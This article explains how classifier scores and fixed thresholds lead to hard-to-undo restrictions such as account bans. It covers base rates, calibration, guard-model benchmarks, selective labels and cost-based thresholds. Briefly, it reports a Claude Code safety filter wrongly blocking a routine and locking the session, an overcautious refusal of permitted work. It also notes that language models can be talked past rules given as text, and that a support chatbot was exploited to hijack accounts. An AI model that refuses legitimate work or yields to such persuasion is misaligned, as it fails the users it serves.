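# When a Classifier's Score Triggers a Restriction That Is Hard to Undo: How Such Systems Fail

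## Classifiers, thresholds and restrictions that persist

Online services handle more posts, payments and requests than any staff could read, so they leave much of the work of stopping spam, fraud and account theft to software. This software usually combines a classifier with a fixed rule. The classifier, a statistical model, scores each case for how likely it is to belong to a class such as "violates the rules". The rule then acts on every case whose score reaches a set threshold, such as by hiding a comment, holding a payment or disabling an account. Classifiers make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends largely on the rule and on whether anyone can undo its effects.

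In 2026, the chat service Discord mistakenly banned users over harmless images. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags those that look similar enough. From May onward it flagged grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and pictures from games, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Discord had expected such errors. A flag was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the image, according to a company statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). But a bug banned the user instead, and the ban "just stayed in place", as GMX (2026) quotes Discord, even after staff had cleared the account. The bug affected about 8,400 accounts, or roughly one in 24,000 on a service with more than 200 million monthly users. Discord says it has restored them all, though a community note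 on its post disputes that.

The image matcher in this story made an ordinary mistake when it confused a chessboard with something else. The lasting damage came from the rule actually applied, since the intended rule would only have made the user wait a while before uploading again.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, uses a spam filter to show how a score becomes a decision. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, but only the first does if the operator sets it at 0.95.

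The system can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless case that it treats as a violation, such as a friend's email sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a violation that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. An operator can also set several thresholds on one model. TSPA, a professional association for people who enforce platforms' rules, describes a system that automatically removes content scoring above 0.99 and sends content scoring between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer.

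Two measures of error sound alike and often get confused. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Google gives the formulas, in which TP, FP and TN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives:

- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly acts on, while precision is the share of the cases it acts on that are real violations. The relationship between them depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations. When violations are rare, a system can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision.

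### A worked example with ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) break the rules and 9,999,000 do not. Its classifier catches 95% of violators and has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The service runs the classifier once on every account and restricts those it flags.

| | Restricted | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
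| Innocent accounts | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 10,949, or about 9%. The service restricts more than ten people who did nothing wrong for every violator it stops. The service could still truthfully advertise that its classifier judges 99.9% of accounts correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that never restricted anybody would be right about 99.99% of accounts.

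Catching all 1,000 violators would barely improve precision, raising it from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, 0.01%, would raise it to about 49%, but about half the restrictions would still be wrong. The base rate matters just as much. In a population where 1 account in 100 is a violator, the original classifier would have a precision of about 91%.

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this arithmetic to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false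 alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be.

Axelsson worried that the security officer who received these alarms would soon learn to ignore them. Ignoring alarms is a weakness, but it is also a crude safeguard, because the officer stops acting on bad ones. A fixed, automatic rule removes both, since it keeps acting on alarms no matter how many earlier ones were bad.

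Figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how much the two ways of counting errors can differ on a real service. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The figures cover different periods, but they are compatible because Meta removes only a very small share of posts.

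A precision of 91% is far better than the 9% in the worked example, probably partly because the mix of violations differs. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. For that reason, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against applying the precision of spam enforcement to the rarer category. An overall average mostly reflects the most common kind of enforcement, so it is weak evidence about rare offences, which often carry the harshest penalties. The figures also cover removed content rather than closed accounts.

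### What the fixed rule adds

A rule with a single threshold discards the information a score carries about doubt. If the threshold is 0.9, the rule suspends an account that scores 0.91 for the same length of time, and with the same notice, as one that scores 0.999. Yet if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of cases scored 0.9 are violations, then 9 in 100 accounts that score 0.91 are innocent, compared with 1 in 1,000 that score 0.999. Anyone who later looks only at the status of the two accounts will see "suspended" for both.

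Almost identical conduct can lead to very different treatment when scores fall on either side of a threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) describes how Facebook scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they changed their settings. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned its author, and an author with a recent violation also lost the right to post for a day. Comments just above and just below the higher threshold were so alike that the researchers could treat the cutoff almost as a randomised experiment.

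The rule also imposes a sticky restriction, which stays in force after the event that triggered it until someone or something lifts it. When a filter blocks one email or a chatbot refuses one request, the error affects only that message, because the system judges the next one afresh. With a sticky restriction, one wrong score affects everything the person tries to do afterwards, however harmless, and if the service repeats its checks, new errors add to the old ones. If the route for lifting the restriction is missing or broken, the result is lock-in, and a wrongly restricted person or process stays restricted. Discord had designed a short pause that would end with a review, but a software fault turned it into lock-in without any change in the classifier.

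### Degrees of irreversibility

Most restrictions can be undone only in part, so a restriction is better described by how long it takes to undo, how much money or effort that requires and from whom, and what stays lost afterwards.

A refused request is a mild restriction, because the user can reword it or go elsewhere and loses only a minute. A locked session is more disruptive because work has built up inside it. Loukides, a technology writer, used an automated routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to gather the day's technology news. One day a cybersecurity safeguard flagged the routine, apparently because its description of a news site mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. Loukides corrected the wording, and the routine then ran normally in a new session. But the old session returned the same error message for every further prompt, even a request to save the corrected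 file to an online repository. Loukides got back to work quickly but lost the context built up in the old session.

The money in a frozen payment usually isn't lost, but it may be released too late, after rent was due or a supplier has cancelled. A freeze can also affect more than the payment. In November 2026 the developer Ed Andersen complained that trying to buy fried chicken with an Android phone had got his Google Payments account frozen. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays creators. Sharma (2026) reports the complaint in *A Google account ban just went viral*, and it rests on Andersen's own description.

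A permanent ban can often be reversed, because an operator that still holds the data can restore the account. That same month, Google did this within a day for another developer, known as Noah, after its anti-hijacking system had disabled his whole account by mistake. But Noah had a post that millions of people saw and a reply from an employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Sharma points out that most people in that position have only the appeal form. Reversing either ban would take the same technical work, but someone with the power to reverse it was more likely to look at Noah's.

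A successful appeal cannot bring back photographs that have been deleted, so the delay before deletion matters a great deal. Google told Noah that it would consider deleting the account from October 24, 2027, almost eleven months after the notice, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*. Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram, had far less time. In March 2026 Meta marked their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal, told her that it would permanently delete all her information and ruled out any further review. *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, retold the case from *The New York Times* as an example of AI error.

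A report to the police is the hardest step to undo because the operator no longer controls what happens next. A company can withdraw an accusation, but it cannot make investigators forget it, return a seized computer or repair a reputation. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The total does not separate out reports that began with a classifier. TSPA argues that, for a death threat, a list of the specific behaviour that would justify action is much more useful to the police than a score above a threshold.

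The order is only approximate. Noah's disabled account was a spare one. A person who depends on each week's pay may suffer more from a three-day hold on wages than from permanently losing a social media profile.

### Why operators choose hard rules

Volume is the most obvious obstacle for an operator that would prefer to have a person weigh every case. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new pieces of content in a quarter, and a reviewer who judged one item every second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years to review 100 billion.

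Speed also matters, because some harm is done before a reviewer could look at the case. Google compares its anti-hijacking software to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access, and the comparison is fair up to a point, because a thief inside an account can change the password and move money within minutes. The law can also impose a deadline, as a German statute of 2017 did by requiring platforms to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a report.

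Operators also want similar cases treated the same way. Human reviewers bring their own experience to borderline material and disagree about it, while a fixed rule gives the same result for the same score every time. A Meta spokesman, responding to criticism, said the company's newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and find 10% more violations. But a faulty rule repeats the same error in every case it applies to. In March 2021, a bug led Twitter to suspend people for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis".

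The evidence for deterrence is better. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments that adults in the United States wrote in the summer of 2022. After Facebook automatically deleted a comment, its author wrote fewer comments that the system hid or deleted. The author also posted less, but that effect faded sooner than the improvement in behaviour. Other participants also broke the rules less in threads with 20 or fewer comments. Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects. So firm, visible sanctions seem to work where quiet ones do not, at least for cases near the threshold. But the sanctions studied were deletions, warnings and one-day suspensions, so the result lends little support to permanent bans.

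The last reason is that nobody can talk their way past a fixed threshold in ordinary code. A support agent may believe a fraudster's story, and a language model given its rules as text may be persuaded to ignore them. Loukides calls such rules "at best advisory". Attackers could also use any route that lets users back into their accounts. 凤凰网科技 reports that in May 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including Barack Obama's former White House account.

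## Whether a score means what it says

A rule that suspends every account scoring 0.9 or more is easier to defend if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten accounts scoring 0.9 really break the rules. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but are often quite different from the actual rate of violations. An operator who treats these scores as probabilities may wrongly restrict several times as many people as expected.

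### Calibration and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an analyst takes cases with a known true status, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of violations there. The most common summary of the result in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between the two numbers, weighted by how many cases fall in each bin:

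ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |v_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, s_b is the average score in the bin, and v_b is the share of the bin's cases that are violations. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0. The table shows the calculation for an invented classifier that scored 100,000 cases.

| Score | Cases | Average score | Share of violations | Gap | Added to ECE |
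|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 90,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.0010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The total ECE is very low, at 0.0065, even though a service that restricted everyone in the top bin would make 350 mistakes per 1,000 restrictions instead of the expected 50. The top bin holds only 1% of the cases, so its gap of 0.30 adds just 0.003 to the ECE. The other 99%, on which the service takes no action, have much smaller gaps and keep the average low.

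An alternative, maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.30. It suits enforcement better, although a large gap in a bin with few cases may be due to chance. Even in the top bin, the gap is calculated by averaging cases that score 0.81 with cases that score 0.999, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.99 would be safe.

### Good ranking with misleading probabilities

A classifier can put cases in the right order and still attach the wrong probabilities to them. Analysts often measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Squaring every score would preserve the order, and therefore the AUROC. But it would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, so the old and new scores can't both match the true frequencies.

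A classifier can also lose its calibration when the base rate changes, even if it separates violations from harmless cases as well as before. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are violations. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the case is a violation. On a live service where 1% of cases are violations, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds at a score of 0.95 fall to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. Test sets for moderation often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so that a model can't do well by giving the same answer every time. Calibration on such a set doesn't carry over to a service where violations are rare.

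### Tests of guard models

Guard models are classifiers that check the requests people send to a chatbot and the answers it gives. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four of them with general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. Hu gave every model about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks and had it decide whether to flag each one. Hu measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its decision.

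Across the five general-purpose models in Hu's main ranking, all of them small and open, ECE over all items ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The dedicated guards did better, averaging an ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that had no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, which implies that its confidence on the harmless items averaged nearly 90% while about 15% of its verdicts on them were right. The low ECE on harmful items doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. A moderator that flagged everything with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 on harmful items, because it would always be right about them, and an ECE of 1 on harmless ones. Even a well-calibrated model would show some gap between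 confidence and accuracy after such a split, because sorting items by the true answer groups its mistakes together, but 0.730 is far more than that would explain. A low ECE doesn't identify a good moderator, since OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE in the ranking and missed 54% of the harmful items.

Hu also tried the standard repair, temperature scaling. It converts each score p to log-odds, divides by a constant T fitted on labelled cases, and converts the result back:

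new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a raw score of 0.99 should have been about 0.85 for one model and 0.62 for another. The correction cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the ranking or any verdict, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

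A rule with a high threshold is more sensitive to the correction. With T at 2.7, only raw scores above 0.999 would still reach a threshold of 0.95. An operator that recalibrates its classifier but keeps the same threshold therefore changes whom it restricts.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of thirteen guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. Average ECE ranged from 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard to 0.258 for Granite Guardian 2B. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but its ECE was 0.138. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Granite Guardian 2B had an ECE of 0.033 on one set of chatbot answers and 0.654 on a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a mosquito. It classified only 28% of those requests correctly.

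A typical guard model reads a conversation and predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues argue that this training rewards a model for reacting to suspicious phrases, such as "credit card details", regardless of context. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then picks the label that gave the better reconstruction. This takes more computation, because by default LLaDA-Guard makes three reconstructions for each assumption, while a typical guard model needs only one pass.

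Because ECE averages over all scores, the researchers also measured the share of all examples that received a wrong verdict with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard had low values on both measures, while Qwen3Guard had a substantially higher rate of these overconfident errors. This rate is more relevant than ECE to hard enforcement, but it still combines confident false positives with confident misses.

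Another of their tests contained only harmless prompts, written to include words typical of attacks on chatbots. Among 113 prompts with two such words, a guard called WildGuard flagged one, with 99.4% confidence, so a threshold of 99% would not have prevented the mistake. Measuring how common such mistakes are would take far more data than a single error in 113 prompts.

### How much data an extreme threshold needs

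An operator planning a severe restriction may look for a threshold high enough to produce no false positives in a test, but that threshold may still produce them in use. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave this warning to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They recommended a simple formula called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

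The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. Any rate higher than 3/n would produce at least one false positive more than 95% of the time.

To support a claim that a classifier wrongly flags at most 1 in 100,000 harmless cases, testers need to run it on about 300,000 harmless cases with no false positives. If one is wrongly flagged, the number needed rises to about 474,000. Hu's benchmark has roughly 700 harmless items. A guard that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.43%, which would restrict about 43,000 innocent accounts on a service with ten million.

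Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe what this uncertainty means for one person. A new test for a genetic disorder affecting perhaps 1 newborn in 250,000 had given no positive results in 13,000 screenings when it came back positive for Casey, the daughter of one of the three. That record was compatible with a false-positive rate of zero, in which case Casey certainly had the disorder. It was also compatible with a rate of 3 in 13,000, the highest that the rule of three allowed, in which case the probability was 1.7%.

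To narrow this down, Smith and colleagues consulted the test's developers and initially guessed that it would wrongly flag about 1 healthy baby in 1,000. After 13,000 clean results, they lowered that estimate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy. An operator has much the same problem when a new detector flags its first account after a trial with no false flags, and an automatic ban doesn't allow for a follow-up test.

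The arithmetic also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the classifier will meet in use. Three hundred thousand variations on a few thousand messages provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent messages would. If reviewers have mislabelled 1 in every 1,000 supposedly harmless cases, about 300 of the 300,000 will actually be violations, so someone has to re-examine every apparent false positive.

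The top scores are also hard to check because few cases receive them. To show that at least 99.9% of cases in the highest range are violations, an operator would need about 3,000 labelled cases from that range, none of them harmless. Collecting that many could take years for a rare offence.

### Drift and uneven errors

Even a thorough test describes only the period and population it sampled. The relationship between scores and violations shifts when customers adopt new slang, a shop starts selling to another country, or offenders change their methods. This shift, called drift, can go unnoticed because the classifier keeps producing scores in the same format.

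In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), who work at Microsoft, tested how well probability estimates hold up on unfamiliar data. They trained models on twelve safety datasets to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct, then tested them on a thirteenth, rotating until each dataset had been the test set. The best-calibrated combination ranked verdicts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.781, but its ECE was 0.206, meaning its estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They recommend using such scores to choose verdicts for a second check and warn against reading them as a guard's accuracy in production. An entirely new dataset is a harsher test than gradual drift, but a service that launches in a new market may face something similar.

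The same score can also mean different things for different groups at the same time. Suppose that 90% of all accounts scoring 0.9 are violators, as they should be. If a minority group makes up a tenth of those accounts, the overall share would still be 90% if it were 92% in the majority and 72% in the minority. But a restricted member of the minority would be three and a half times as likely to be innocent as a restricted member of the majority.

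Language is an obvious source of such differences, because a classifier is trained on fewer examples of some dialects and languages than of others, and because the words people use about themselves also appear in abuse aimed at them. In Hu's test, two models flagged a harmless sentence in which someone called coming out to their parents hard but freeing. But one sentence doesn't establish a rate, and Hu gives no breakdown by group or dialect. Hu tested only English, as did Lek and colleagues, so their calibration figures don't show how the same guards treat speakers of other languages.

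*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer measurement, using more than 500,000 real online applications to open an account at a large bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. A simulated operator set its threshold to wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants. In the first round, it actually flagged about 8% of honest older applicants. By the last round, after it had repeatedly retrained the classifier on its own decisions, it flagged 30% of them but still measured the rate as 5%.

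### Why blocked cases distort the next model

The operator in this experiment could not see the problem because blocked applicants never got the chance to prove themselves honest. When the bank opens an account, it eventually learns whether the account was fraudulent. When it lets a payment through, it learns the same from whether the cardholder disputes it. A blocked payment provides no such evidence, so the operator finds out about many of its false negatives but almost none of its false positives.

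Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a closely related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to work from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, often those who already look ill, and so misjudge how accurate the preliminary test is. Content moderation is somewhat easier in this respect than payment screening, because a reviewer can still read and judge a deleted comment, while blocking a payment prevents the event that would have provided the evidence.

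Selective labels remove the part of the calibration table that an operator most needs. If the invented service above blocked every payment that scored 0.8 or more, it could fill in the first four rows, where the gaps are small, but not the last. It could recalibrate on the remaining cases but would still have to guess what happens above the threshold. The missing outcomes also limit comparisons between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a decision-maker can directly compare how often it accepts people from each group, because that requires no outcomes. Comparing how often it wrongly rejects them requires outcomes for the people it rejected, which it doesn't observe.

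Retraining can turn this ignorance into a growing error. According to Pombal and colleagues, fraud teams commonly record blocked applications as confirmed fraud and train the next model on them. Suppose the first model wrongly blocks some honest people who share a trait, such as an unusual kind of email address. The records list them as fraudsters, so the next model treats the trait as stronger evidence of fraud and blocks more people who have it. The operator checks the new model on validation data that contain the same false labels, so many of the wrongful blocks are counted as correct.

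The researchers simulated this over four rounds, each a month apart. They also tried setting separate thresholds to equalise the measured false-positive rates of older and younger applicants. The real rates still tended to move apart as bad labels accumulated, because the operator was equalising figures that were already wrong. Discarding old training data, a common practice, seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and actual error rates but widened the gap between the age groups. The experiment covers one bank's data and a short period, so the 30% is not a forecast for other services. It does show that the measured rate can stay at 5% while the real rate for one group nearly quadruples.

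### Random release and reject inference

The most direct remedy is to let through a small random share of the cases that the rule would block and see what happens. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Monedo, an online lender, did this with small loans in Spain. It approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

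Monedo's scores clearly separated better borrowers from worse ones, but it usually approved only 20% to 40% of applicants. If the applicants in the two samples were comparable, the figures imply that between 16% and 27% of the people it turned down would have repaid. Without the random approvals, Monedo would have had no direct way of knowing how many would have.

Learning this was expensive, since about 1,300 of the random loans went bad. The same trade-off applies to payments. Suppose a company blocks 100,000 payments a month, of which 80% are fraudulent, and releases 1% of them at random. If each fraud costs $200, the company loses about $160,000 a month to learn its precision to within about 2.5 percentage points. For a group that accounts for 5% of the blocked payments, it would have only 50 released cases and a margin of error of about 11 points. Measuring precision costs even more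 at extreme thresholds. If a thousand released payments all proved fraudulent, the company could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of such blocks are mistaken.

Randomly releasing suspected fraud can lose money and harm customers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Randomly releasing credible threats of violence or images of child abuse would be unacceptable, but reviewers can examine a random sample of removed material without restoring it. Appeals also supply some labels, but only for people who appeal.

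Credit scoring has a cheaper method called reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten approaches on Monedo's data, using the randomly approved loans as the test. Labelling every rejected applicant as a bad borrower gave the worst result, an AUROC of 0.668, while ignoring the rejected applicants gave 0.798. Fraud teams that record every blocked case as fraud risk similar damage, although it would be smaller where nearly all the blocked cases are fraudulent.

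The researchers' own method, which adds inferred labels for a small, carefully selected set of rejected applicants, achieved the best result, 0.817. In a simulation where they knew every outcome, the method recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to selective labels.

Inferred outcomes were more useful for checking a model than for training it. In the simulation, a lender that tested its model only on accepted customers would have expected about 1% of its new loans to go bad, when the true figure was 21%. The researchers' method also includes rejected applicants. It assigns each one a random outcome weighted by an existing score, repeats this many times and averages the results, which roughly halved the error in the estimate. The researchers calculated that on a typical loan of $375, better checking would add about $29 in profit, compared with $3 for better training.

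A hard threshold makes all such inference more difficult. Judges differ in leniency, so some release defendants whom others would have held, and researchers can use those disagreements to estimate what would have happened if the people in custody had been released. A fixed rule treats everyone above the threshold alike, so it creates no such comparisons. Researchers can also give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones, but this helps little if no accepted case is similar enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include every relevant factor. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study of consumer credit, which found that the assumptions behind reject inference hold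 only under narrow conditions.

Reject inference therefore reduces the need for random release but does not eliminate it. An earlier paper on the method, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), says its real test is a sample that includes applicants the lender would normally reject and whose outcomes are known, which a lender can obtain only by accepting some of them. The method also requires the lender to keep detailed records on people it turned down. Monedo's data held 2,409 items on each application, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that storing such data raises difficult questions of privacy and consumer protection.

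## Setting the threshold for an action that cannot be undone

An operator with perfectly calibrated scores still has to decide how sure to be before acting. Half of the accounts that score 0.5 are innocent, which may be tolerable if the penalty is a short delay but is very hard to defend if the penalty is a lifetime ban. In decision theory, the threshold follows from the harm each kind of mistake does.

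### The cost-based threshold

Let p be the probability that a case is a violation, C_FP the cost of wrongly restricting an innocent person, and C_FN the cost of missing a violation. Restricting does damage only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

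which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule in a slightly more general form. The harm from each mistake need not be measured in money, and only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold. An operator that cannot put a figure on either mistake may still be able to judge that one is ten times as bad as the other.

If a wrongful restriction does 1 unit of harm and a missed violation does 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If making the restriction permanent raises the harm to an innocent person from 1 to 90, the threshold becomes 90/100, or 0.90. An account that scores 0.5 should receive the temporary restriction but not the permanent one, although the evidence against it is the same.

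The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. Most of the $1,000 payments it refuses just above that threshold will be honest.

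The formula requires real probabilities. If the scores only rank cases well, an operator can instead try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes a tool for this. *SecureBank* (2025) used the same approach for bank fraud, with a cost of 1 for each false positive and 50 for each missed fraud. At the best threshold, the system caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and flagged 34 honest cases, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. The cost of 50 was assumed for the experiment, so another bank could not simply copy the threshold.

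*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tuned classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, because attacks are very rare and it wanted almost never to flag ordinary users. These weights apply to error rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, so the weights do not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack.

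Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point then adds one missed attack, while raising the false-positive rate by one point adds about 10,000 false alarms. Weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

### Choosing between restrictions

An operator usually has several possible responses, and comparing each only with doing nothing can make the harshest look better than it is. Suppose again that a missed violation does 10 units of harm. A week's suspension prevents 6 of those units if the person is guilty, but does 10 units of harm if the person is innocent. A permanent ban prevents all 10 but does 90 units of harm to an innocent person.

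The ban is better than doing nothing above a threshold of 0.90. It prevents only 4 more units of harm than the suspension but causes an innocent person 80 more, so the threshold for choosing it over the suspension is 80/84, or about 0.95.

| Probability of a violation | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | Leave the account alone |
| 0.625 to 0.95 | Suspend it for a week |
| Above 0.95 | Ban it permanently |

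If the suspension prevented all the harm from the offence, the ban would never be the response with the least expected harm at a score below 1. The case for a permanent restriction therefore depends on how much harm it prevents beyond what the suspension would, which is often much less than the total harm from the offence.

The same reasoning supports a low threshold when the response is very mild. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange with a chatbot and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. More false positives are acceptable at the first stage because the user does not notice the second check.

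### The value of waiting

Waiting is sometimes better than either acting or leaving a case alone. Economists studied this choice in decisions about land. Clearing a forest cannot be undone, but a developer who waits can still clear it next year, when people may know more about its worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, this value exists only when the decision is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

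Similarly, suppose a suspected account has a 0.95 probability of being a violator, and that a wrongful permanent ban does 90 units of harm and a missed violation does 10. Banning minimizes expected harm when the probability is above 0.90, so if the only choices are to ban the account or leave it alone, the operator should ban it. But the operator could also freeze the account for a day, which would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent user, and have someone review the case before deciding on a ban.

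| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the account alone | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Ban it immediately | 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 |
| Hold it for a day, then review it perfectly | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, plus the review |
| Hold it for a day, then review it but leave 40% of wrongful cases uncorrected | 0.05 × (1 + 0.4 × 90) = 1.85, plus the review |

A perfect review is worth having if it costs less than 4.45, and the flawed one if it costs less than 2.65. Even a rather poor review can therefore justify delaying a ban when the score is well above the threshold for one. The advantage of a review shrinks as certainty grows. At a probability of 0.999, an immediate ban has an expected cost of only 0.09, so a review that costs more than that is not worthwhile.

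These figures assume that the hold stops all the harm and that the reviewer never frees a violator. If either assumption is wrong, some harm gets through and the hold becomes less attractive. With the flawed review, the hold loses its advantage over an immediate ban once about 28% of the harm gets through, even if the review is free.

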